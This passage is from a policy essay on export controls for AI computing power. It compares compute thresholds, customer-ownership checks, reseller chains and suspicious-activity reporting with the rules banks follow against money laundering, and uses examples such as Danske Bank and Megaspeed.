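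To compare the two measures, suppose a data center has 12,000,000 TPP of Nvidia's H100 chips and a customer uses all of them for 90 days. The calculation assumes the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed, because they rarely reach it while waiting for data and for each other. TPP includes the bit length, so dividing it by 16 gives the rated speed in 16-bit operations, which are common in training.

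| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 12,000,000 TPP ÷ about 15,800 TPP per H100 | About 760 |
| Rated speed | 12,000,000 trillion ÷ 16 | 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Time | 90 days × 86,400 seconds | 7.8 million seconds |
| Computing done | Speed × time × 0.4 | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Share of 10^26 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^24 ÷ 10^26 | 2.3 percent |

The cluster would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order and the example the US Chamber of Commerce gave. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 33,000 H100s. If the customer used 8-bit operations instead, the chips could do twice as many, which would raise the total to 4.7 × 10^24, but the cluster's TPP would stay the same. A FLOP threshold should therefore specify the number format.

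The rule's threshold is low by the standards of the largest American developers, but a cluster of that size is still useful. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was competitive with leading American models, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower links between chips. A cluster at the threshold could supply that many hours in about five months. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wants to limit who can run advanced models, as well as who can train them, and 760 chips can serve a finished model to many users.

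Installed speed is easy to check but doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A customer with 700 H100s for a year stays below 12,000,000 TPP, while one with 800 for an afternoon exceeds it, although the first can do more than a thousand times as much computing. A cumulative count of operations ranks the two correctly, but the provider learns the total only as the work proceeds and has to decide which jobs to count together. Total FLOP over a fixed period seems the better measure for a domestic reporting duty, where nobody needs a license in advance. Installed speed is probably the only practical measure for exports.

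### Adding up what belongs together

Since 1987 banks have had to treat several cash transactions as one if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. The rule covers transactions at different branches and cash machines, and some armored-car deliveries. Banks find it hard to follow because the person at the counter may not be a customer, and the teller cannot know whether that person will come back later that day. Some of the banks GAO interviewed therefore record the identity of everyone who brings in cash. One large bank starts recording at $500, and three others wait until a single transaction exceeds $10,000. Another large bank had encountered currency transaction reports (CTRs) with more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that such reports mix unrelated payments.

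The November rule addresses the same problem by adding up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Counting each building separately would make little sense when developers are outgrowing single buildings. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join AI clusters across regions, because one site cannot power and cool enough chips.

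Unlike a bank, however, which adds up transactions by person, the linked-data-center test adds up computing capacity by network. This suits training, since unconnected sites are of little use for a single large run. It suits inference less well, because separate sites can process separate queries without being linked. The test may also be too broad for a large cloud company, since most of its data centers could count as one because it routinely moves work between them.

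It is also unclear which customers' computing power an operator must add together. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the threshold as applying to computing power provided to "an entity" from the countries concerned, while Morrison Foerster write of "companies", and the Bureau's own introduction uses both. Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. Together they have about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, but each has only about 1.6 million. Commerce could settle this in the final rule.

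The counting period matters as much as where the threshold is set. A bank's count restarts each business day. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce never enforced and has now rescinded, used a calendar year. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a law-firm summary, describes an allowance of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each final recipient, in any number of shipments. That was about 1,700 H100s, and a recipient could have received the same number again the next January. The November rule avoids this reset by counting all the computing power provided, whenever the chips arrived.

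For a general duty on compute providers, adding up compute use by customer, as banks do with transactions, looks better than adding it up by network. A provider already has to know which accounts belong to the same customer to send the bills, and unlike a bank, it does not serve walk-in customers it doesn't know. This approach would still miss a customer that splits its work between providers, unless the providers pooled their data.

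### Keeping the number up to date

Inflation lowers the real value of the cash threshold, so more harmless payments cross it each year. A compute threshold can become too low and too high at the same time, so that it captures ordinary customers but misses dangerous models.

A fixed threshold becomes too low as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach the November rule's threshold, compared with 760 H100s. The smaller cluster is no more powerful, but more companies can afford one. A cumulative threshold also becomes too low, because cheaper computing encourages larger training runs. Egan and Heim cited estimates that the computing used in training doubles every six to 12 months, and expected a growing number of developers to cross a fixed threshold.

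Better algorithms let developers get the same results with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would need about 4 × 10^24 by December 2026, and the 760-chip cluster could train it in about five months. The estimate is uncertain and the pace may have changed, but even half that pace would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

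No price index can correct for both changes. Raising the threshold would spare ordinary customers but let more capable models go unreported, and lowering it would do the reverse. Someone has to judge repeatedly which error is worse, so Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly with industry.

The history of the CTR suggests that requiring an agency to review a threshold is not enough. The Treasury has had the power to change the $10,000 figure by regulation since 1972, but it left the figure alone even after Congress set a deadline for reviewing it. FinCEN does revise its border orders, which lapse if it does not act. A compute threshold should likewise expire on a fixed date, perhaps after a year or two, unless the agency publishes a new number or explains why it is keeping the old one.

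## Identifying the customer and its real owners

Once a customer crosses the threshold, the provider has to establish who it is. The provider can easily confirm that a company exists, but finding the people who own or run it is much harder, and banks have no reliable way to do it.

### The bank's two ownership tests

Since May 2018, FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence Rule has required American banks to identify the beneficial owners of most companies that open an account, using two tests. Under the equity test, the bank records every person who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of the company. Under the control test, it records one person with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive or treasurer. The bank therefore records between one and five people for each company.

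The bank then verifies each person's identity, usually from a passport or driver's license. This shows that the person is real, but not that the person owns the company. The bank may rely on what the customer says about ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the customer's account. A launderer whose cousin agrees to pose as the owner can pass the check with the cousin's genuine passport.

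Even an honest answer can leave out the person who matters. Suppose an investor owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 40 percent of the customer, and many small shareholders own the rest. The bank multiplies the stakes:

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24 percent

The investor is one percentage point short of the equity test's threshold. But a 60 percent stake normally lets the investor decide how the holding company votes its 40 percent, which may be enough to win most shareholder votes at the customer. The control test identifies the investor only if he or she also has a senior job at the customer and the customer names him or her. If the customer has a hired chief executive, it can name that person instead, and the bank may never hear of the investor.

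British law instead treats a person with a majority stake in a holding company as holding all the shares that company holds, so the investor in the same chain has 40 percent of the customer and counts as an owner. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 likewise covers people who control a company that holds 25 percent or more of the customer. Multiplying the stakes shows who would receive the profits. The British method comes closer to showing who controls the customer, which matters more for computing power because a government wants to know who decides what the chips are used for.

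### Asking for anonymous companies

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a customer can hide behind a company. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to establish who their customers were. The researchers never completed a purchase. They counted a reply as compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of an identity document.

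They varied the emails at random. In some, the sender came from a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. In others, the sender worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or had a profile meant to suggest terrorist financing, which included work for Islamic charities. In other versions, the sender mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

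Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Surprisingly, firms in tax havens did best. A customer would have had to approach about 25 of them to get one offer of an untraceable company, compared with about 12 firms in developing countries and about eight in rich countries that were not tax havens. Rich countries had spent years pressing the havens to check customers, but had done less about their own firms. American law did not require company formation agents to identify their clients.

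Firms were less likely to reply to customers who appeared to be financing terrorism, but treated those who appeared corrupt much like anyone else. Mentioning the rules, even along with the penalties, made no clear difference. Offering extra money made firms less likely to ask for certified documents.

The experiment is more than a decade old, and some firms might have asked for documents later, before completing a sale. Ignoring an email may also have been a polite way to refuse. But the results are evidence against any compute rule that would trust a company because it is registered in a respectable country, since a customer incorporated in Delaware could at that time be harder to trace than one from Jersey.

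### The American register that closed

Congress tried to fix this with the Corporate Transparency Act. Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*, a law-firm summary, explains that Congress passed the Act on January 1, 2021, to stop criminals from misusing anonymous shell companies. Companies would report their owners to FinCEN. The Act defined owners more broadly than the bank rules did because it counted everyone with substantial control instead of just one manager, so the investor with 24 percent might well have qualified.

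*FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, describes what happened to the reporting duty. It began on January 1, 2024, and covered about 32 million companies. Courts blocked it in late 2024 and early 2025, and in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies and then exempted them. The duty then applied only to about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the United States. A final rule of August 11, 2026, made the exemption permanent and took effect three days later.

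Any company formed in the United States is exempt from reporting its owners to FinCEN, "regardless of size, structure, or ownership". A Chinese company that wants to rent chips through an American subsidiary can therefore set one up in Delaware without telling FinCEN who owns it. Foreign companies covered by the rule still have to report their owners, but only the non-American ones. FinCEN will delete the information it already holds on Americans all at once.

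In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the reporting burdensome for millions of law-abiding owners and said that ending it would not compromise national security. To grant the exemption, the Treasury also had to find that the reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to investigators.

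This finding is hard to reconcile with another part of the same decision. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN reaffirmed that it is important for banks to collect owners' details when a company opens an account. If the details are useful in a bank's files, they would presumably be useful in a government database, where investigators could search them without first knowing which bank to ask. The Treasury's argument about cost is stronger, since nearly all of the 32 million companies were harmless. Banks also lost a database they had hoped would help with their own checks, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*.

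### Checking owners once

FinCEN's proposal of November 17, 2026, would reduce how often banks have to identify and verify a company's owners. Under the 2018 rule, a bank had to do this again each time the company opened another account. FinCEN has already granted relief from this requirement, and the proposal would make the relief permanent. A bank would still have to repeat the check if it learned something that cast doubt on its records, or if its own assessment of the customer's risk required it.

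Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports the Treasury's argument that this would cut unnecessary work, which is also an aim of the wider loosening of AML rules in 2026. WilmerHale agrees that repeatedly asking a customer for the same information has little value and causes a lot of friction. The drawback is that a bank may miss a change of ownership that a routine question would have revealed.

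Two other changes are more controversial. Banks would no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when identifying an owner. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. The proposal also confirms that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work if other risk factors justify it. The administration says both changes would protect banks from illicit finance. WilmerHale warns that Congress, the states or a later administration may examine how banks justified such questions and whether they passed the answers to immigration authorities. The proposal is open for comment until January 19, 2027.

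A one-time ownership check would work less well for compute providers than for banks. If a Chinese company buys a Singaporean firm that already rents a large cluster in Malaysia, the cluster's user now has a Chinese parent, even though nobody has opened a new account or moved a chip. The November 2026 remote-access rule also covers changes after delivery, so the operator has to learn about the sale even if, as Morrison Foerster points out, it had no part in the original export. The operator could require large customers to report a change of ownership before it happens and to confirm their ownership every year.

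### Public and restricted registers

Since 2016, Britain has kept a free public register of people with significant control of companies. It covers people who hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, who can appoint most of the board, or who otherwise exercise significant influence or control.

For years, however, nobody verified the entries. Global Witness, a campaign group, analyzed the register in 2018 and found more than 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. The registry gained stronger powers to question and reject filings in March 2024. In November 2025 it began to require directors and owners to prove their identity, with a transition period for existing ones. The identity checks should prevent infants from being listed as owners, but a real person can still pose as the owner, as can happen at a bank.

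In 2018 the European Union required its members to open their registers of companies' real owners to the public. Its Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg, ruling that it interfered too much with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries quickly closed public access. Authorities still have access, and banks can still consult the registers when they check customers.

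A 2024 EU directive restores access to registers of companies' real owners for people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. It also covers people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering or terrorist financing. A compute provider would usually be checking owners to comply with export controls, so it may not qualify. A compute law that relied on these registers would have to explicitly give providers access.

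The British register is therefore the most useful of the three to a compute provider, despite its errors, because the provider can consult it. Even a false entry can help if it contradicts what the customer told the provider. But the register mainly covers British companies, and a customer can incorporate elsewhere.

### The ultimate parent's headquarters

A bank traces a customer's ownership until it reaches a human being. For computing power, Commerce instead looks at where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, regardless of where that parent is incorporated. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so its subsidiaries abroad count as having a Chinese parent.

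Commerce introduced this test for AI chips in November 2023 to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through subsidiaries in other countries. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement had survived.

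The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31. The guidance confirmed that exporters still needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, wherever the buyer itself was located. Until further notice, "bona fide" data-center operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing chips they already had.

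Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operator," and they advise exporters to investigate each customer's corporate structure and headquarters. The guidance also does not define "headquarters" or give a percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent. Without a definition of "headquarters," an exporter dealing with a company that has moved has to judge whether its managers really run it from the new location. Manus, for example, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

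The May guidance concerned companies that receive chips. The November rule applied the same test to companies that rent them, which the Bureau of Industry and Security called a "logical extension" of the existing controls. But the due diligence required by the rule is broader than the test, because it covers ownership by any "persons" in the countries concerned, not only by parent companies. If a person in China owns a Singaporean company outright, the license requirement may not apply, because that person is not a parent company with a headquarters. The operator must still look for such an owner, but the rule's introduction does not explain what should happen if it finds one.

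### Companies that blacklisted companies own

A third test is written into the regulations but suspended. A company on the Entity List could often avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. In September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the affiliates rule, extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies own 50 percent or more.

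BIS counts ownership percentages differently from a bank. Its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that stakes held by listed companies are added together, along with stakes held by companies that are restricted because of their owners. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a second company, which owns 50 percent of a third. Multiplying the stakes would give the listed company only 30 percent of the third. But the second company is already restricted, so its full 50 percent counts, and the third is restricted too.

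The rule put the risk of uncertain ownership on the exporter. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but could not determine the size of that owner's stake had to seek a license, according to International Trade Insights (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025) adds that a significant minority stake or shared board members would call for further investigation. BIS acknowledged that ownership data was hard to get in some countries, but warned that exporters could be liable even for innocent mistakes.

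The rule was in effect for only about six weeks. The United States suspended it from November 10, 2025, after trade talks with China. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* recounts that China suspended its new restrictions on rare-earth exports in those talks. BIS estimated that a year's suspension would save exporters just 245 license applications, so most of the work was probably checking owners rather than applying for licenses.

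The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as part of the trade truce. As of early December 2026, the rule is not in effect, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. Until then, a subsidiary is not restricted just because a listed company owns it, though exporters must still investigate warning signs.

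The tests can give different answers about the same customer. Here the customer is a company based in Singapore that wants to rent more computing power than the November rule's threshold:

| Who owns the customer | Bank's equity test | Ultimate-parent test | Affiliates rule, if it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Shenzhen company that is not on the Entity List and has only small shareholders | Nobody to record | License needed | No restriction |
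| One private individual living in Shanghai, not on any list | Record the individual | Probably no license needed | No restriction |
| Two listed Chinese companies with 30 and 25 percent, and a Singaporean fund with 45 percent | Depends on who owns those companies and the fund | Unclear, because neither Chinese company is plainly the parent | Restricted, because the listed companies own 55 percent together |

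A rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies needs the ultimate-parent test, but it should also set an ownership percentage and define control. A rule meant to find out who is building dangerous models must also identify the people who own the customer, because a wealthy individual can own a developer directly.

### What a provider can check without a register

A provider outside the United States may have few public records to consult. Singapore, where many companies that rent chips in Malaysia are likely to have a subsidiary, requires companies to record who controls them but does not open those records to the public. A provider can still get useful evidence about each part of the chain:

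| What the provider needs to establish | Evidence it can obtain | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The customer exists | Extract from the company registry, tax number | The company may be an empty shell |
| Its immediate owners | Share register, registry filings | A nominee may hold shares for someone else |
| Its ultimate parent | Audited group accounts, Legal Entity Identifier database | A private group may publish no accounts |
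| The parent's headquarters | Annual report, tax residence, where senior managers work | The official head office may be nominal |
| The source of the money | Payment from a bank account in the customer's own name | Someone else may have funded the account |

Over two million companies have a Legal Entity Identifier, a reference code that regulators promoted after the 2008 financial crisis. Each company is asked to name its ultimate parent, defined as the highest company in the group whose consolidated accounts include its figures. Commerce could adopt this definition, which auditors already apply. It would not cover every case, because a company can decline to name a parent for several reasons, such as being owned directly by individuals.

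None of this evidence would expose a secret agreement in which the registered owner takes orders from somebody else. The provider can ask the customer to certify that no such agreement exists, which at least makes lying a breach of contract and, if the law provides for it, an offense. It can also check whether the declared owners could plausibly fund the order. If a two-year-old company with three employees and no product orders 800 chips, the provider should ask where the money came from.

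Banks serve millions of companies and cannot investigate each one like this, but a compute provider with a few dozen customers above the threshold can. A compute rule should therefore require each of those customers to document its whole chain of ownership, up to the ultimate parent and the people in control. The rule should also bar the provider from serving a customer above the threshold while any link in that chain remains unexplained. This would cause some delay for honest customers with complicated investors, so the provider should be able to start the checks well before the chips are available.

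## Finding the customer's customers

A provider can trace a customer's owners and still not know who uses its chips, because the customer may rent them to others. Banks have long had the same problem, since many of their customers are other banks with customers of their own.

### A payment through three banks

A correspondent account is an account that one bank holds at another to make payments through it. Foreign banks need these accounts to pay in dollars, because most dollar payments pass through banks in the United States.

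Suppose a timber trader in Central Asia owes $200,000 to a supplier with an account in New York. The trader's small local bank has no account there, but it keeps dollars at a larger bank in the region, which does. The payment then takes three steps:

1. The local bank deducts $200,000 from the trader's account and sends a payment order to the regional bank.
2. The regional bank deducts the money from the local bank's account and sends an order to the New York bank.
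3. The New York bank deducts the money from the regional bank's account and adds it to the supplier's.

The New York bank can see the trader's name because the payment order must include the payer's details. But it knows little else about the trader, since the local bank keeps the passport copies, ownership papers and account history. The name is of little use if the trader is a shell company.

The local bank in this example has a nested account, meaning it reaches the New York bank through another bank's correspondent account. In a payable-through account, the foreign bank's customers can write checks on the correspondent account and make deposits into it directly, almost as if they were the New York bank's own customers.

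### What the New York bank has to check

In February 2001, Senate investigators working for Carl Levin reported that American banks were opening correspondent accounts for foreign banks they had barely examined, and that launderers were using nested accounts to reach the American banks. Section 312 of the PATRIOT Act, passed that October, requires American banks to assess the risk of each foreign bank they serve and to monitor its account. It also requires them to examine certain foreign banks more closely, such as those with offshore licenses, and to find out who owns each of these banks and which other foreign banks use its account.

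Section 311 lets the Treasury act against a foreign bank or country it finds a "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury can demand extra records or, at the extreme, bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the target. FinCEN proposed such a ban in February 2018 against ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail, although the ban had not taken effect.

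Neither section generally requires the New York bank to investigate the timber trader. FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016) likewise says that a bank must examine the foreign bank it serves, including its owners, its kinds of customers and its AML controls, but need not check each of that bank's customers. If a payment looks odd, the bank asks the foreign bank about the customer behind it, for example who owns the customer and where the money came from. It usually asks after the payment has gone through. If the answer is slow or poor, the bank may file a SAR, restrict the account or, if it cannot manage the risk, close the account.

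The foreign bank must disclose any nested accounts, and the correspondent must also look for undisclosed ones. For payable-through accounts, FATF also expects the correspondent to be able to identify the ultimate user and get that user's documents from the foreign bank on request.

FATF had a practical reason to stop there. The largest banks hold accounts for thousands of other banks, so checking everyone behind those accounts could mean checking millions of people. Banks told the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, that uncertainty over how far to check was a main reason for cutting correspondent relationships. FATF feared this would push payments into less regulated channels.

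Bankers object that the line is blurry. A bank that asks who owns its customer's customer and where the money comes from is already doing much of the work of vetting that customer, and a supervisor may later blame a bank that didn't ask. FATF's guidance is also nonbinding, so it cannot protect a bank from a stricter national regulator. The opposite criticism, which goes back to Levin's investigators, is that the New York bank relies on the honesty and competence of a foreign bank that earns fees from the customers it is supposed to check.

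### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

The largest known failure of this arrangement began in 2007, when Danske Bank, Denmark's biggest bank, bought a Finnish bank with an Estonian business. That business served many non-residents, mostly companies controlled from Russia and other former Soviet countries. Many were registered in places such as Britain and the British Virgin Islands.

The law firm Bruun & Hjejle, which Danske hired to investigate, reported in 2018 that about 10,000 non-resident customers had moved around €200 billion through the branch between 2007 and 2015. That sum includes lawful payments, and nobody has established how much of it was criminal. But the investigators examined 6,200 of the customers first and considered the great majority of them suspicious.

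As early as 2007, the Estonian supervisor criticized the branch's controls, and Russia's central bank warned the Danish supervisor that the branch's customers were taking part in payments of doubtful origin, possibly worth billions of rubles a month. Danske's head office had trouble checking for itself because the branch kept its own computer system and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian.

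The branch needed large banks to move its customers' dollars, and press reports identified them as JPMorgan, Deutsche Bank and Bank of America. JPMorgan ended its relationship with the branch in 2013, which protected JPMorgan, but the branch could still move dollars through New York because the other two banks kept processing its payments until 2015.

In December 2013, Howard Wilkinson, who ran the branch's trading unit, warned head office in an email that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. He had looked in the public register for one customer, a British partnership called Lantana Trade. The partnership had filed accounts as a dormant business while moving millions through the branch. Internal auditors confirmed serious failings early in 2014, yet Danske took until the end of 2015 to close most of the non-resident accounts. The public learned the outlines of the case from the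 Danish newspaper *Berlingske* in 2017.

Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2022 to conspiring to commit bank fraud, and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. It admitted that the branch had processed $160 billion through American banks for non-resident customers. It also admitted lying to those banks about the customers and the branch's controls.

The American banks had asked the kinds of questions that FATF recommends, and Danske had answered them falsely, so more questions of the same kind would not have helped much. Section 312's stricter tier would not have automatically applied either, because the branch belonged to a Danish bank and operated inside the European Union. The most useful check on Lantana was done by one employee using a free public register. The correspondents were still partly to blame. New York's financial regulator found in 2020 that Deutsche Bank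 had failed to stop suspicious transfers worth billions of dollars from the branch.

### Resellers, brokers and landlords

Computing power can pass through as many hands as a payment. A company that owns a data center may lease space and electricity to a cloud company, which installs its own chips and rents them to a broker, which finds an AI developer to use them. Each firm sees only part of the arrangement:

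| Firm | Its customer | What it can observe directly |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Cloud company | Space and electricity used |
| Cloud company | Broker | Number and type of chips, hours of use |
| Broker | AI developer | The developer's documents and stated purpose |

The chips often change hands several times before anyone rents them. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through distributors, system builders and cloud companies, as the technology site Tom's Hardware notes, so the company may not know the final user either.

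Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities and report the same AI training runs that the providers themselves had to report. The provider would have passed those reports to Commerce and would have had to stop supplying any reseller that failed to report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person who has an account with an American provider and uses it to supply somebody else. A second reseller that bought from the first would not have had such an account, so it would have fallen outside the definition. The first reseller would have checked the second, but apparently nobody would have had to check the second one's customers, which is the same problem that nested accounts create in banking.

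The November 2026 remote-access rule avoids that gap by covering data centers that provide "direct or indirect access" to computing power. If an operator in Malaysia rents 800 H100s to a Singaporean company that rents all of them to a company in Shenzhen, the Shenzhen company has indirect access to more than the threshold, and adding another reseller would not change that.

The operator's liability still depends on "knowledge", so it has a reason to investigate a reseller with obvious links to China. But the Bureau of Industry and Security does not say in its summary of the rule how many layers down the operator must look. The November rule covers every layer but leaves the operator to work out what to do, without instructions like those in the 2024 proposal, which covered only one layer.

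The threshold makes this harder. Suppose the same operator rents 1,500 H100s to the Singaporean company, which serves customers from several countries. If Chinese companies use 700 of the chips, the operator needs no license, but if they use 800, it probably does. The operator's meters show 1,500 busy chips in both cases.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Officials and the press now discuss the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company incorporated in Singapore, more than any other. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 into possible export violations. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

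Singapore began its own inquiry in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police suspected false declarations about server purchases. Companies under investigation had bought servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. In February 2026, police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offenses over the declarations. However, they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and issued her a stern warning. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

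Neither country appears to have charged Megaspeed as of early December 2026. The company told the press that its business is "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In late November, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce did not say in the listing that any diversion took place.

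Public information about Megaspeed's customers comes from the press. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of internal records showing about $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025. That total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it does not measure sales. Alibaba's Singapore unit appears often in the records, and about $300 million of the total is cloud contracts between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Renting chips to a Chinese company was not in itself an export violation under the Bureau's long-standing opinion, so even accurate records of such customers would not prove that Megaspeed broke the law.

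*DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Speedmatrix, one of the listed subsidiaries, rented 18 megawatts of capacity from the data-center company DayOne, which is now ending the contracts. If each H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 18 megawatts could run roughly 10,000 of them, or about 13 times the November threshold. A landlord can therefore tell from an electricity contract that a tenant is large enough to investigate, even if it cannot tell who uses the tenant's chips.

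The investigations also show how evidence gets split between countries. Singapore says it learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the joint inspection, some months into its own inquiry. It also says it has received little help in getting information from Supermicro, the American company that supplied servers. If police struggle to trace the machines across borders even with legal powers, a data-center operator that has only a contract to rely on will find it harder.

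### Three ways to deal with resellers

A compute rule could require the operator to identify every user, however many resellers stand in between. This would be unworkable for a bank with thousands of correspondent accounts, but FATF's reason for not requiring it of banks does not apply to the few customers who use hundreds of chips. Identifying every user also lets the operator add up what each one rents from different resellers. If a Chinese company rents 300 H100s from each of three resellers in the same data center, each reseller sees a customer well below the threshold, and only someone who knows the users of all three can notice that the company has 900 chips. The main objection is that resellers will not want to give their customer lists to an operator that could take their business. They could send the names to the regulator or an independent auditor instead.

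Relying on the reseller's checks would be cheaper, because the reseller already deals with the user, has a contract and probably speaks the language. The operator would examine the reseller's procedures, test a sample of its files and reserve the right to demand any customer's documents, as FATF recommends for banks. This is adequate for small users, since there isn't much reason to investigate them twice. For large users, it repeats the weakness that the Danske case exposed, because a dishonest reseller can pass along false answers.

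Under certification, a government or an auditor it approves would inspect resellers and publish a list of those that pass. One inspection could then serve every operator, and a small reseller could show that it is trustworthy instead of losing business because operators distrust resellers in general. Commerce set up a similar program in 2024, offering to approve foreign data centers in advance as recipients of AI chips. But a certificate goes out of date, and Danske's Estonian branch was licensed and supervised throughout the years when suspicious money moved through it. American inspectors would also need permission to work abroad. Singapore cooperated in the Megaspeed inspection, but its government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

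Operators could rely on resellers, preferably certified ones, for users below the size threshold, but should have to identify every user above it themselves. Even FATF's standard supports this, because a reseller's customer usually runs its work directly on the operator's machines, which resembles a payable-through account more than an ordinary payment between banks.

For the threshold to be enforceable, resellers would have to disclose their largest users and any other resellers they supply, and give each user the same identifier across all the data centers it uses. FATF suggests that money-transfer firms keep separate bank accounts for their own business and their customers' business. Resellers could similarly separate the chips they use themselves from those they rent out. If a reseller refuses to name a user above the threshold, the operator should refuse to supply the capacity, because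 without the name it cannot know whether it needs a license.

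## Reporting suspicious activity

A compute provider that has identified every large user still has to decide which of them to report to the government. Banks make a similar judgment when they decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The United States introduced the SAR in 1996, partly to catch launderers who kept their cash transactions below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

### From an alert to a report

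Suppose a bakery that usually deposits about $3,000 a week receives $140,000 from a foreign trading company and sends most of it to a third country two days later. The bank's monitoring software produces an alert because it has a rule about money that leaves soon after it arrives.

An analyst then looks at the bakery's account history and file. Most alerts end at this stage. If the owner has just sold a building to the trading company, the analyst closes the alert. If nothing explains the money, the analyst passes the case to a more senior colleague, who decides whether to file a report.

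A bank must file if a transaction, or several together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following, as GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) sets out:

- The money comes from a crime, or somebody is trying to hide that it does.
- The customer arranged the transaction to evade BSA requirements, for instance by structuring cash deposits.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

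The bakery's transfers meet the last test, even though the bank cannot name a crime. For money services businesses, the minimum is $2,000.

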